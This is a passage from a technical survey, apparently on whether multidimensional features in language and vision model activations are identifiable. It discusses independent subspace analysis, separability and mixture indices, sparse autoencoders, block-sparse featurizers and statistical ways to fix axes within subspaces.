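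In one cluster the days of the week lie in order around a circle, in the plane of the second and third principal components. The first component measures intensity, which also sets the radius of the circle, so Engels and colleagues describe the whole shape as a cone. The conference version of their paper, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), gives two results for the plane of the circle:

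- a separability index of 0.9506 bits;
- a mixture index of 0.4750, with ε = 0.1.

The second result means that one thin band contains almost half the points. Engels and colleagues compare these numbers with the scores of other clusters rather than with a fixed standard. They average each index over up to four planes, formed by components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5, and then rank the clusters by S × (1 − M). The cluster for the days ranks 9th out of 1,000. The clusters for the years of the 20th century and the months, which also show visible circles, rank 15th and 28th.

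The ranking depends on how the two indices are combined. When Engels and colleagues used the clusters' positions on the two separate lists instead, the days came 8th and the years 12th, but the months fell to 105th.

### Rotations are not enough

In the ISA theorem, a block is irreducible only if no invertible linear map splits it. Engels and colleagues allow only rotations and shifts, which can change whether a block counts as irreducible.

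Let s₁ and s₂ be independent and uniform on the same interval, and let f = (s₁ + s₂, s₂). The values of f fill a parallelogram with angles of 45 and 135 degrees. Two independent coordinates that each range over a bounded interval would fill a rectangle. Rotations preserve angles, so no rotation can turn the parallelogram into a rectangle or make the coordinates of f independent. But subtracting the second coordinate from the first turns f into (s₁, s₂), whose coordinates are independent.

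Even the best rotation for f, 45 degrees, leaves a mutual information of 1/4 nat (0.36 bits). A uniform disc has a mutual information of ln π − 1 nats (0.21 bits) at every angle. The disc therefore has a lower separability index than f, even though f splits completely and no linear map can split the disc.

Whitening f before the search solves this problem. Independent coordinates with unit variance are white, and white versions of the same data differ only by a rotation, so a search over rotations of the whitened data covers every invertible linear map. After whitening, the minimum for f drops to zero, while the minimum for the disc stays at 0.21 bits. Engels and colleagues divide all the points by a single number, which does not whiten them. Whitening does not change the mixture index, which is already optimized over all v and c.

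### The mixture condition

The mixture condition has no counterpart in ISA. Suppose a feature encodes three breeds of dog as the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which form a triangle in a plane. Three points cannot form a grid with at least two rows and two columns, so the triangle is irreducible in the ISA sense, but Engels and colleagues count it as a mixture. The sheared pair f, by contrast, is reducible in the ISA sense but irreducible by their definition.

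Taken literally, the mixture condition makes any finite set of points in a plane reducible. We can draw a line through one or two of the points and choose the axes so that b is zero on that line. The points on the line form the lower-dimensional part, and the others form the rest. Seven points on a circle would therefore be reducible, although Engels and colleagues want their definition to count such a circle as a single feature. The index avoids this problem because it measures the fraction of points in the best band. With ε = 0.1, the best band contains two of the seven points, so the index is 2/7, or 0.29. For the four corners of a square, it is 0.5.

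### Counting only active inputs

Engels and colleagues calculate both indices using only the inputs on which a feature is active, whereas the ISA theorem is about the distribution of all the data. Restricting the inputs this way can create dependence or hide it.

Suppose two independent scalars are each nonzero in 10% of observations, with nonzero values spread symmetrically around zero. Over all observations, they split perfectly. At least one is nonzero in 19% of observations, and both are nonzero in 1%. If we keep only the 19%, the scalars become dependent, because whenever one is zero, the other must be nonzero. Their separability index is then 0.75 bits. Each scalar is zero in 9/19 of the remaining observations, so the mixture index is at least 0.47.

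Conversely, latitude and longitude can be independent among place names but dependent over all words. If the feature is zero for all words that are not place names, a nonzero latitude guarantees a nonzero longitude. No linear map can then split the feature over all words, because both new coordinates would be zero for all those words, and independent coordinates cannot be zero only together. The axes are identifiable from the place names alone but not from independence over the whole text. A claim that a feature is irreducible should therefore state which inputs the analyst used.

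The table compares the result for the days of the week with exact values for simple distributions. The separability index is in bits, and the mixture index uses ε = 0.1.

| Distribution | Can a linear map split it? | Separability index | Mixture index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four corners of a square | yes | 0 | 0.50 |
| Seven points on a circle | no | 1.95 | 0.29 |
| Uniform disc | no | 0.21 | 0.08 |
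| Sheared pair f | yes | 0.36 (0 after whitening) | 0.11 |
| Two sparse scalars, active inputs only | yes, if we include all inputs | 0.75 | at least 0.47 |
| Days of the week in GPT-2, estimated | | 0.95 | 0.475 |

On the two indices, the days of the week score more like the two sparse scalars than like seven exact points. But the plot shows the days in order around a circle, and two sparse scalars would form a cross, so the days are not two independent scalars. These indices alone cannot establish that the feature is irreducible.

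### Thresholds

Engels and colleagues also tested the indices on synthetic features. One feature they had labelled irreducible had a separability index of 2.68 bits and a mixture index of 0.18, which fits the label. They had also labelled another feature irreducible, but its indices were 0.25 bits and 0.26, and they conclude in the caption that it is probably both separable and a mixture.

In that caption, less than 0.5 bits counts as a sign of separability, a standard the uniform disc would also meet. If a mixture index of 0.26 is evidence of a mixture, then 0.475 for the days of the week is stronger evidence of one. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the indices give a "possibly subjective" degree of reducibility.

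The threshold for merging blocks in NDM is also hard to choose. Huang and Hahn estimate the mutual information between blocks from distances between neighbouring points, then divide it by the blocks' combined dimension, which can make a strong dependence look small. Suppose two 32-dimensional blocks each contained one coordinate of the days-of-the-week circle and were otherwise independent. Their mutual information of 0.95 bits, divided by 64, would be about 0.015 bits per dimension, so a threshold above that would leave the circle split between the two blocks.

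### Errors in estimating mutual information

Estimates from a grid of cells are too high on average, because some cells contain more points than others by chance. For N points and independent coordinates, the average error is roughly

(cells − rows − columns + 1)/(2N) nats,

where we count only the part of the grid that the data can reach. Two independent uniform coordinates with unit variance reach 24 × 24 cells. With 10,000 points the error is about 0.04 bits, but with 1,000 it is about 0.4 bits. The true mutual information for this pair is never above 0.44 bits, even when the axes are 45 degrees off. With 1,000 points, an analyst could easily take the independent pair for an irreducible block.

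A grid can also make the estimate too low. On a perfectly thin, uniform ring, the first coordinate determines the second up to its sign, so the true mutual information is infinite. The grid estimate is finite because it uses only the cell each point falls in, not the point's exact position.

Shuffling helps judge the first kind of error. The analyst keeps the first coordinate of every point but randomly reassigns the second coordinates among the points. This removes the dependence without changing the distribution of either coordinate. If the original estimate is well above the estimates from many shuffles, the coordinates are dependent at that angle. If it isn't, the data are compatible with a split, but the test may have missed a weak dependence.

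A separability index of exactly zero does not fix the axes, because a white Gaussian plane has zero mutual information at every angle. The analyst should therefore look at how the mutual information changes with the angle. For the pair of uniform coordinates, it rises steeply on both sides of the minimum, reaching 0.12 bits after a turn of 5 degrees.

For nearly Gaussian sources, the curve is almost flat. If two independent, symmetric sources each have an excess kurtosis of 0.1, the mutual information at the worst angle is only about 0.0005 bits. Errors in the grid estimate would hide this difference even with 10,000 points. The analyst could then say that the plane appears to split, but not along which axes. The plane might also be irreducible, with a dependence too weak to detect.

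### Blocks with more than two dimensions

Splitting a d-dimensional block into parts of k and d − k dimensions means choosing k(d − k) angles. Splitting a three-dimensional block takes two angles, so a sweep with 1,000 values for each has a million combinations. Splitting a four-dimensional block into two planes takes four angles, which gives a trillion combinations. Splitting a 32-dimensional NDM block in half takes 256 angles, and every other value of k requires a separate search.

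The mutual information also becomes harder to estimate. With 40 cells per axis, a four-dimensional grid has 2.56 million cells, most of which would be empty. Póczos and colleagues say that estimating multidimensional entropy takes a lot of computation.

Engels and colleagues avoid this search by averaging over planes, but the average can miss dependence among three or more coordinates. An example is the random signs s₁, s₂ and s₃ = s₁s₂ from the section on the uniqueness theorem, scaled to (3s₁, 2s₂, s₃) so that PCA finds these axes. Every plane in the average then has a separability index of zero, although the three-dimensional block is irreducible. The test may have overlooked features of this kind. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable multidimensional features, and one explanation they consider is that most such features have more than two dimensions.

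ICA followed by grouping, described in the previous section, takes less computation. To group the coordinates, Póczos and colleagues treat them as points in a network and link each pair with a strength equal to their mutual information. They then divide the network into clusters with strong links inside and weak links between them. In a simulation with 30,000 samples, they recovered ten sources of two to five dimensions this way without knowing the dimensions in advance. They warn that pairwise dependence isn't always sufficient for ISA, and the three signs are an example.

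An analyst can adapt this approach to test a single block:

1. Whiten the block, using either all observations or a stated subset.
2. Run ICA from several random starting rotations.
3. Group the coordinates by their pairwise mutual information.
4. On new data, test whether the groups are independent as wholes, by shuffling all the coordinates of one group together.

The last step can detect dependence among three or more coordinates if the groups are small enough for a reliable estimate. If the groups pass, the block probably splits, and any group with a single non-Gaussian coordinate has an identifiable axis. If no grouping passes, the block may be irreducible, or ICA may have missed the right axes.

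### Clusters of latents as a starting point

These tests assume that the analyst starts with the right subspace. Engels and colleagues obtained theirs by clustering SAE latents, and a cluster may omit latents that belong to a feature or include latents that do not. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) examines attempts to group latents after training and calls the results "possible but unreliable". One reason is that some latents respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes it harder to tell from joint activity which latents belong together.

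The choice of points within the subspace also matters. The same paper compares several ways of plotting the days of the week and colours from groups of three latents. Projecting the original activations onto the span of the latents' directions reproduced the continuous shape more faithfully than plotting the SAE's partial reconstructions.

Engels and colleagues applied their indices to partial reconstructions, which may have raised the mixture index. When only one latent in a cluster is active, the reconstruction lies exactly on that latent's line, whatever the shape of the underlying feature. If this happens often, a thin band along the line will contain many points. An analyst can check for this by recalculating the index from the projected activations.

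## Whether the guarantee holds for neural network activations

The uniqueness theorem assumes that X = AS, where the mixing matrix A is invertible, the blocks of S are mutually independent, the covariance is finite and there is no noise. To apply it to a neural network, an analyst takes X to be the activation vector at one layer for inputs drawn at random from a collection of text or images. Of these four conditions, the analyst can safely assume only finite covariance.

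### Covariance, noise and independence

A language model's input is a limited number of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so its activations take only finitely many values. Their distribution therefore has a finite covariance and no exactly Gaussian component. But a direction that sums many small features can be close to Gaussian, and the analyst may then need a great many samples to detect the difference.

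Noise is harder to judge because the network computes its activations without measurement error, but a sum of learned features does not reproduce them exactly. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained four kinds of SAE on activations of the language model Pythia-160M, after scaling them to unit length. The mean squared errors were between 0.148 and 0.179, so the SAEs left 15 to 18% of the squared length unexplained. We can't treat this remainder as independent noise, because it may include features that the SAEs missed, and these may depend on the features they found.

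Mutual independence is also doubtful, because real features are often related. A token that names a day rarely names a month, and words about cooking tend to appear together. If two features are dependent and no change of basis separates them, ISA puts them in one block. A third feature that depends on either of them joins the same block, and this may continue until one block contains the whole activation. The ISA would then be correct but useless, because it wouldn't separate any features.

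### More features than dimensions

An invertible A requires as many source coordinates as activation dimensions. Many interpretability researchers think that networks represent more features than this by letting them overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Engels and colleagues extended the idea to features with several dimensions. Under their multidimensional superposition hypothesis, an activation is the sum of sparse, low-dimensional, irreducible features that far outnumber the activation's dimensions and lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

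Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, write a version of the hypothesis as

x = V₁z₁ + … + V_F z_F + ξ.

The columns of Vᵢ span the subspace of feature i, zᵢ contains the feature's coordinates in that subspace, and ξ is noise. On any input, at most s of the F features are nonzero, with s much smaller than F. The inner product of two unit vectors from different subspaces is at most μ, a small number. A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 384 mutually perpendicular planes, but many more that are nearly perpendicular.

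If there are more source coordinates than dimensions, no matrix W recovers the sources as WX, so the projectors AₘWₘ from earlier sections do not exist. The uniqueness proof then fails at its first step, which requires both solutions to be invertible functions of X.

Superposition does not destroy all identifiability. Suppose all sources are independent, non-Gaussian scalars and no two columns of A are proportional. Let a second solution of the same kind, with columns bⱼ, give the same distribution. The logarithms of the characteristic functions then satisfy

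Σ fᵢ(aᵢᵀu) = Σ gⱼ(bⱼᵀu)

for small u. If a₁ were not proportional to any bⱼ, the shifts from the proof of the Darmois-Skitovich theorem would remove every function except f₁ and show that source 1 is Gaussian. Every column therefore appears in both solutions, up to scale. The data determine the directions, though not how much of each direction a given observation contains.

Blocks do not have even this guarantee. Let s₁, …, s₅ be independent and uniform on the same interval around zero, and let

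X = (s₁ + s₃, s₂ + s₃ + s₅, s₄ + s₅).

Two analysts could decompose X as follows:

X = (s₁ + s₃, s₂ + s₃, 0) + s₄(0, 0, 1) + s₅(0, 1, 1)
X = (0, s₂ + s₅, s₄ + s₅) + s₁(1, 0, 0) + s₃(1, 1, 0)

Both solutions consist of one two-dimensional block and two scalars, all independent. No linear map splits either block into independent coordinates, because the block's values fill a hexagon, and independent coordinates with these ranges would fill a parallelogram. Yet one analyst reports a horizontal plane and the other a vertical one. The theorem already fails with four source coordinates in three dimensions. A stricter definition of irreducible, under which a block cannot be a sum of independent parts on different lines, would rule out both solutions and leave the five separate directions.

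### What sparsity can put in place of an invertible matrix

In that example, every source is active all the time. If only a few blocks are active on each input, the activations lie in the spans of small groups of subspaces, and these spans can reveal the subspaces. An elementary argument shows this for an idealised case with four conditions:

- Exactly s blocks are active on every input, and there is no noise.
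- Any 2s subspaces are linearly independent, so vectors taken one from each add up to zero only if all of them are zero.
- Given which blocks are active, the activation has zero probability of falling into any smaller subspace of their span.
- The active sets vary enough that, for every block, some collection of sets has only that block in common.

Suppose two solutions meet these conditions with the same s, and let V be the span of one active set in the first solution. Finitely many spans of the second solution must cover the activations from this active set. A span that contains only part of V contains these activations with probability zero, so some span of the second solution must contain all of V. The same holds in reverse, and no span of s blocks contains another in the same solution, so the two solutions have the same spans. By linear independence, the intersection of two spans is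 the span of the blocks they share. The smallest nonzero intersections are the individual subspaces, so these must be the same in both solutions.

This argument identifies the subspaces up to order, but not the basis within each one. It does not require the blocks to be independent. Each input also has only one set of contributions, because the difference between two sets would be a sum over at most 2s subspaces that equals zero. But real activations are not noiseless sums of exactly s features, and the argument gives no bound on the error when they are only approximately so.

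Small overlaps guarantee linear independence if s < (1 + 1/μ)/2. Dalili and Mahdavi cite this as a sufficient condition for a greedy algorithm to find the active blocks when the dictionary is known. Their GPT-2 model has 4,096 groups of six directions in 768 dimensions. If every group used all six, averaging over pairs shows that μ would be at least 0.087. The condition would then allow at most six active groups, but the model uses 20. Recovery may still succeed, because the condition is not necessary, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

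### When two sparse autoencoders must agree

Nelson and colleagues ask when two SAEs trained on the same distribution learn the same dictionary. Their theorem has four main assumptions:

- **Low error:** both SAEs reconstruct almost every activation closely.
- **Near-preservation of length:** take the latents active on either of two random inputs, and any code z that uses only these latents. With dictionary D, the squared length of Dz must lie between (1 − δ)|z|² and (1 + δ)|z|².
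- **Richness:** for any latents i and j, two random inputs sometimes share i and no other latent. They also sometimes share none, while i is active on one and j on the other.
- **Diversity:** for every set of latents that occurs together, their values fill some region of positive volume.

Under the theorem's assumptions, the dictionaries and codes from two runs agree up to order, sign and a small error that vanishes as the reconstruction error goes to zero. The theorem therefore identifies directions. But it only guarantees that the runs match each other, so both could learn a dictionary that differs from the features the network uses.

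A second theorem in the paper shows why a stable dictionary is not enough. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5. An encoder can write the point (1, 1) as the sum of the first two, or as 0.745 times the sum of the last two. Both codes have two active latents and no error. The assumption about lengths excludes this case if both pairs occur, because the four directions are linearly dependent.

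This ambiguity resembles the choice of basis inside an ISA block, and the theorem's assumptions exclude it. If two latents always occur together, an analyst can rotate them inside their plane without changing the fit. The richness assumption rules out such pairs, because any two inputs that share one of the latents also share the other. Multidimensional features can also violate the diversity assumption. The coordinates (cos θ, sin θ) of a ring lie on a curve, which has no area, so two latents that together represent only the ring violate it.

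Nelson and colleagues corrected the diversity assumption after finding, while formalising the proof in the proof-checking language Lean, that their original version was too weak. It required codes to vary among inputs that share a set of active latents in one SAE, but the proof needs them to vary even among those inputs that also share a set of active latents in the other SAE.

The stability test compares SAEs trained with different random seeds by matching their latents. TopK, the standard method, keeps the largest coefficients. AbsTopK keeps the largest in absolute value, so it allows negative ones. iSAE adds a penalty that favours the length condition, and iSAE-ME also uses a five-step encoder. The results for Pythia-160M are below. Code overlap is the number of matched latents active in both runs, divided by the number active in either.

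| Model | Squared error | Mean cosine of matched latents | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On synthetic data made from 4,096 random directions, iSAE-ME reached a cosine of 0.999 and an overlap of 0.997. On Pythia it had the lowest error but was the least stable of the four. Nelson and colleagues suspect that problems in training cause this instability. Multidimensional features could also cause it, because they can violate the theorem's assumptions, but this experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations.

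### When one group recovers a subspace

Dalili and Mahdavi's method, SASA, resembles the Vanilla BSF but adds a penalty that lowers the rank of each group's reconstruction map D_kE_k, where E_k is the encoder and D_k the decoder. Their recovery theorem covers a single feature of dimension d, at least 2, whose values are uniformly distributed on a sphere of radius t. It applies when there is no noise, only one group may be active at a time, and each group has at least d directions. If the penalty weight is between 0 and t²/d, every global minimum of the expected objective sends almost all inputs to the same group, and the range of that group's map is the feature's subspace.

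The theorem identifies a subspace but not a basis, and a sphere has no special axes. PCA would also find the subspace, since all the data lie in it, but the theorem also shows that the objective does not divide the feature among several groups. By contrast, for an SAE that penalises the sum of absolute coefficients, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding one more direction inside the subspace to a perpendicular basis of it lowers the expected loss, provided that the penalty is not too large. The symmetry of the sphere still leaves the SAE's directions undetermined.

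The theorem does not cover superposed inputs. The bound on the number of samples also assumes a single noiseless feature. For a plane in 768 dimensions, with an error of 10% of the radius and 95% confidence, the bound is about 530,000 samples, although any two non-parallel samples determine the plane exactly.

| Result | What it identifies | Up to | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISA theorem | subspaces | order and basis | no superposition between blocks |
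| Argument from spans | subspaces | order and basis | exact sparsity, no noise |
| Nelson and colleagues | directions and codes | order, sign and a small error | no two latents always active together |
| Dalili and Mahdavi | one subspace | basis | a single feature, uniform on a sphere |

### Tests with known features

Fel and colleagues tested recovery on synthetic data with 128 features in 128 dimensions. Half the features were line segments and half were curved or flat shapes such as circles, discs, spheres and helices, so together they had about 237 source coordinates. Each observation was the noiseless sum of four different features chosen at random, so any two features occurred together about a quarter less often than if they were independent.

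Each feature was matched to the block whose activity best predicted the feature's presence. The score, R², is the share of the variance in the feature's true contribution that the block reproduced, and it does not change if the basis inside the block rotates. The three BSFs scored between 0.93 and 0.97. An SAE scored about 0.53, even though it could use as many of its best-fitting latents as the feature had dimensions. An oracle given the true subspaces and which of them were active scored 0.99.

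The gap between the BSFs and the oracle could exist even if the learned subspaces are correct. An encoder that projects each activation onto the correct three-dimensional subspace also picks up, on average, 3/128 of the squared length of each of the other three active features, or about 7% in total. Its R² would then be about 0.93. The test was favourable to all the methods, because Fel and colleagues reported each one at its best settings from a sweep.

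Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, trained the Grassmannian BSF with ten random seeds on similar data, with 256 three-dimensional blocks and four active at a time. Its mean R² was 0.77, compared with 0.36 for the single latents of an SAE of equal size. They used fixed settings, which may explain why the BSF scored lower than in the earlier test. A single block almost always recovered each line segment, sphere, helix and torus well, but recovery of the other shapes varied from seed to seed.

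A feature that no single block captured was usually split between two nearly perpendicular blocks, each containing part of the feature's variation. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks began to respond to the feature at about the same time, and their subspaces grew more similar for a while before moving apart. Changing the number of blocks did not prevent the splits, and allowing more blocks to be active made them more frequent. The cause of the splits remains unclear.

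Non-identifiability is unlikely to be the cause of the splits. The features vary continuously, exactly four are active, and any eight of the random subspaces are almost certainly linearly independent in 128 dimensions, so by the argument from spans, the data determine the subspaces. For each feature, at least one of the ten seeds also produced a single block that captured it. The splits must therefore come from the BSF's objective or its training.

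### Why a split is worse than a rotation

Suppose a feature is the ring (cos θ, sin θ). If a block contains the whole plane, rotating its basis leaves the feature's contribution intact. If instead one block contains the first axis and a perpendicular block contains the second, each block reproduces only half of the variance. The norm in the first block is |cos θ|, which falls to zero at two points on the ring, so the feature seems absent there. The points at θ and −θ have the same value in this block, although they may lie on opposite sides of the ring. Removing the first block leaves the second coordinate in the activation.

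When a feature is split across two blocks, no rotation inside either block can reunite it. An analyst must find the other half before looking for better axes. The split is also not a correct ISA, because the two blocks are dependent. When Jerpelea and Ananthram removed blocks from BSFs trained on two vision models, DINOv3 and CLIP, they found that most features were spread over several blocks, and they had to remove quite a few at once to see the effect.

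Their remedy changes how the BSF selects its active blocks. For each input, the BSF goes through the blocks in order of decreasing norm and skips any block whose subspace overlaps too much with that of a block already chosen. Two blocks that share a feature then can't divide an input between them, so each learns to represent the whole feature. Once their overlap is large enough, the block that has been chosen over the other more often keeps the feature permanently. On data in which some features tend to occur together, this raised the fraction of well-recovered features from 0.77 to 0.90. The rule relies on different features having little overlap. The random subspaces in this test ensure that, but related features in a real network may overlap more.

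### Co-occurrence and mutual exclusion

Features that occur together may end up in the same block. Suppose two scalar features are always present together but have independent values. Putting them in one block uses one of the k active places instead of two, so the BSF's objective rewards merging them. Jerpelea and Ananthram found blocks that contained up to three linear features, which they attribute to giving every block three dimensions. A block that uses three dimensions may therefore not be a single three-dimensional feature, so the splitting tests from the previous section are still needed.

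The BSF's mean R² was 0.77 both when the features occurred independently and when they were moderately correlated. Correlation lowered the scores of methods that train an ordinary SAE and then group its latents by their joint activity, from 0.60 to 0.41 for one method and from 0.65 to 0.59 for another.

Dependence between blocks could therefore come from one split feature or from two features that tend to co-occur. To distinguish these cases, an analyst can project the activations onto both subspaces, using only inputs on which at least one block is active. The projections are strongly dependent for the split ring, but two separate features may have independent values whenever both are present.

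Huang and Hahn argue that networks superpose mutually exclusive features and keep features that occur together more nearly perpendicular. They trained a small model to store 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features formed two independent groups of 20, with at most one feature active in each group at a time. The model stored the two groups in perpendicular five-dimensional subspaces and superposed each group's 20 features within its subspace. NDM recovered the two groups from the activations alone.

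This example fits the ISA theorem if each group counts as a block, because the groups are independent and their subspaces do not overlap. Superposition inside a block does not prevent this. The analyst only has to restrict the data to the ten dimensions in use.

The same data can also be described as sparse in single directions. Only one feature in a group is active at a time, so the group's values lie on 20 lines, which an SAE could represent with 20 latents. Likewise, seven latents, one active at a time, exactly reproduce seven points on a circle, and so does a single two-dimensional block. The argument from spans does not distinguish between these descriptions, because it assumes that a feature has zero probability of falling on any one line in its plane, while each of the seven points has probability 1/7.

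### Known variables in GPT-2

NDM requires its subspaces to be perpendicular to each other and to fill the activation space together, so it allows superposition within a subspace but not between subspaces. Huang and Hahn tested whether these subspaces match variables that GPT-2 Small uses. Earlier researchers had worked out how this model completes two kinds of sentence, one about who receives an object and one about the years an event starts and ends. The five tests covered the previous token, the position of the sentence's subject at two layers, the subject's name, and the last two digits of the starting year.

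In each test, they took every subspace in turn, replaced its coordinates with those from an input where the variable was different, and measured the change in the model's prediction. They summarised how unequal the effects were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if a single one accounts for nearly all of the total effect. NDM's average score over the five tests and three versions of the measure was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces from clusters of SAE latents, the best baseline, and 0.21 for random subspaces.

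| Version of the measure, averaged over five tests | NDM | SAE clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Effect as measured | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Effect divided by the subspace's dimension | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Effect divided by the subspace's variance | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Without the adjustments for size, the two methods score almost equally, and the SAE clusters do better on the subject's position at layer 8 (0.73 against 0.63) and the subject's name (0.74 against 0.50). The adjustments are reasonable, because a large subspace can have a large effect just by containing more of the activation. But NDM's advantage depends on them, and its scores come from the settings that did best on these same tests.

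A high score shows that one subspace contains most of a variable. Rotating the basis inside a subspace would not change the score, because the test always replaces all of the subspace's coordinates. The test does not compare separate runs, so it cannot show whether NDM would find the same subspaces from a different starting point.

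## Statistical information that fixes the axes inside a subspace

Independence does not determine the axes inside an irreducible block, so choosing them requires other information, such as variances, the order of the samples, related datasets or the shape of the distribution. These sources justify the choice to different degrees. A rule that returns axes for almost any data is only a convention, which makes separate runs agree but gives no evidence that the data have special axes. If most data have no basis that satisfies an assumption, then finding such a basis is evidence of special axes.

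### Variance

Variance ordering applies PCA to the block's contribution, as Fel and colleagues do for BSFs. It assumes that lengths in the original units are meaningful and that the block varies more in some directions than in others. It fixes the axes up to sign, except that directions with equal variances can still rotate among themselves. An evenly filled circle and the seven points from earlier have the same variance in every direction, so any rotation of the axes in the plane is still possible.

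Nearly equal variances cause trouble in finite samples. Suppose we stretch the uniform disc so that its variances along two perpendicular axes are λ₁ and λ₂. With N independent samples, the standard error of the first axis's angle is about

√(2λ₁λ₂/(3N)) / (λ₁ − λ₂) radians.

For 10,000 samples, this is 0.3 degrees if the variances are 4 and 1, but 5 degrees if they are 1.1 and 1.

Variance ordering is a convention, because every covariance matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors. Meinecke, Ziehe and colleagues warn in *Estimating the Reliability of ICA Projections* that PCA returns an orthogonal basis even when the correct one is not orthogonal. For example, if the points of a block lie on two lines 60 degrees apart, with the same spread along each, the first principal axis runs midway between the lines, and neither principal axis coincides with a line.

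### Time structure

If the samples come in a meaningful order, an analyst can also use the covariance between each sample and the next. This assumes that the coordinates along some set of axes are uncorrelated with each other at every time lag but have different autocorrelations (correlations with their own past).

Suppose two independent Gaussian signals have mean zero, variance 1 and lag-one autocorrelations of 0.9 and 0.3. Both are multiplied by the same random volume, which stays constant during a recording but varies between recordings, with a mean square of 1. The resulting coordinates S₁ and S₂ are dependent because both tend to be large in magnitude in a loud recording. At any single moment their joint distribution is rotationally symmetric, so its shape gives no information about the axes.

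The lagged covariances do give such information. Turn the axes by an angle t:

Y₁ = cos t · S₁ + sin t · S₂
Y₂ = −sin t · S₁ + cos t · S₂

The covariance between Y₁ at one time step and Y₂ at the step before is

−0.9 sin t cos t + 0.3 sin t cos t = −0.3 sin 2t.

Its size is 0.3 sin 2t for a turn of angle t, up to 90 degrees. It reaches 0.10 after a turn of 10 degrees and 0.3 after 45 degrees, and is zero only at multiples of 90 degrees, where the turn just swaps the axes or changes their signs. Listing the coordinate with the larger autocorrelation first fixes the order, so only the signs remain free.

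If both autocorrelations were 0.9, the lagged covariance would be zero at every angle. *Independent Vector Analysis* (Anderson, Fu and colleagues, 2013) gives the general condition for ICA with one dataset. Independent sources are not identifiable if and only if two of them are Gaussian and their covariance matrices across time are proportional. Two Gaussian sources with different autocorrelations are therefore identifiable, although Comon's theorem would exclude them if sample order were ignored. Theis and colleagues add that time structure makes the uniqueness of a signal subspace easier to prove, because second-order quantities are enough.

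Time structure also fails for a point that moves around a circle by the same angle ω at every step, starting from a random position. In white coordinates, its lag-one covariance matrix is

cos ω  −sin ω
sin ω  cos ω

in every rotated basis. Knowing how the point moves does not help to choose axes, because the motion is the same relative to all of them.

A single lag can produce axes even when the assumption is false, because a symmetric lagged covariance matrix always has perpendicular eigenvectors, as in PCA. A second lag can test the assumption. In the example with 0.9 and 0.3, if each signal is a simple autoregressive process, the lag-two autocorrelations are 0.81 and 0.09, and the lag-two covariance of the turned axes has size 0.36 sin 2t. Both lags therefore give the same axes. If they had given clearly different ones, no axes would have satisfied the assumption.

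### Linked datasets

Independent vector analysis (IVA) extends ICA to several datasets about the same events, such as recordings of one scene by different devices. Each dataset X⁽ᵏ⁾ = A⁽ᵏ⁾S⁽ᵏ⁾ has its own unknown mixing matrix A⁽ᵏ⁾. The sources within a dataset are independent, but each may depend on one source in every other dataset.

Anderson and colleagues prove when this model is identifiable. If the samples are independent of one another, identification fails exactly when there are two sources, m and n, and some group of one or more datasets such that:

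- within the group, both sources are Gaussian;
- neither source depends on its counterparts outside the group;
- the covariance matrices of the two sources across the group satisfy Rₘ = DRₙD for some invertible diagonal matrix D.

As an example, take two datasets with two Gaussian sources each, all with unit variance. The first source has a correlation of 0.8 with its counterpart in the other dataset, and the second has a correlation of 0.2. In each dataset alone, the cloud of points is round. If we turn the axes by s in one dataset and by t in the other, the covariances between non-matching coordinates are

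−0.8 cos s sin t + 0.2 sin s cos t
−0.8 sin s cos t + 0.2 cos s sin t.

Both covariances are zero only if cos s sin t and sin s cos t are zero, which means that the axes in both datasets have turned by multiples of 90 degrees. If both correlations were 0.5, the two covariances would also be zero whenever s = t, so the analyst could turn both datasets by any common angle.

This calculation is canonical correlation analysis, an older method that finds the most strongly correlated directions in two datasets. Like analysis with a single time lag, it always returns axes. Lahat and Jutten (2019), in *Joint Independent Subspace Analysis*, explain that for two Gaussian datasets, a change of basis in each makes all the covariance matrices diagonal at once, whatever block sizes the analyst assumed. These directions are unique if and only if the generalized eigenvalues are distinct. In the example,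 the eigenvalues depend on the correlations 0.8 and 0.2.

With three datasets, such axes may not exist. Suppose each dataset contains a two-dimensional block in whitened coordinates. Dataset 1 correlates most strongly with dataset 2 along dataset 1's horizontal axis, but with dataset 3 along a direction at 45 degrees to that axis. Then no axes in dataset 1 match single axes in both of the other datasets, so the block does not split.

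Joint ISA allows such blocks. Lahat and Jutten study Gaussian datasets in which every block has the same dimension in each dataset. If all the covariance matrices of each block, within and between datasets, are invertible, their theorem says that the subspaces are not identifiable exactly when two blocks i and j of equal dimension satisfy

Sⱼ⁽ᵏˡ⁾ = Ψ⁽ᵏ⁾ Sᵢ⁽ᵏˡ⁾ Ψ⁽ˡ⁾ᵀ for all datasets k and l.

Here Sᵢ⁽ᵏˡ⁾ is the covariance between block i in dataset k and the same block in dataset l, and the matrices Ψ⁽ᵏ⁾ are invertible. When the equation holds, a change of basis makes the two blocks statistically identical, so their normalised sum and difference fit the data as well as the blocks themselves. Blocks of different dimensions can't be confused in this way. However, *Joint Independent Subspace Analysis by Coupled Block Decomposition* (Lahat and Jutten, 2018) shows that some models are never identifiable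 if a block's dimension differs between datasets.

The links therefore identify subspaces that no single Gaussian dataset could reveal, but they do not fix the axes inside an irreducible block.

### Environments and auxiliary variables

Sometimes the analyst also observes a variable u with each sample, such as the environment where the sample was collected. Coordinates that are dependent overall may be independent given u.

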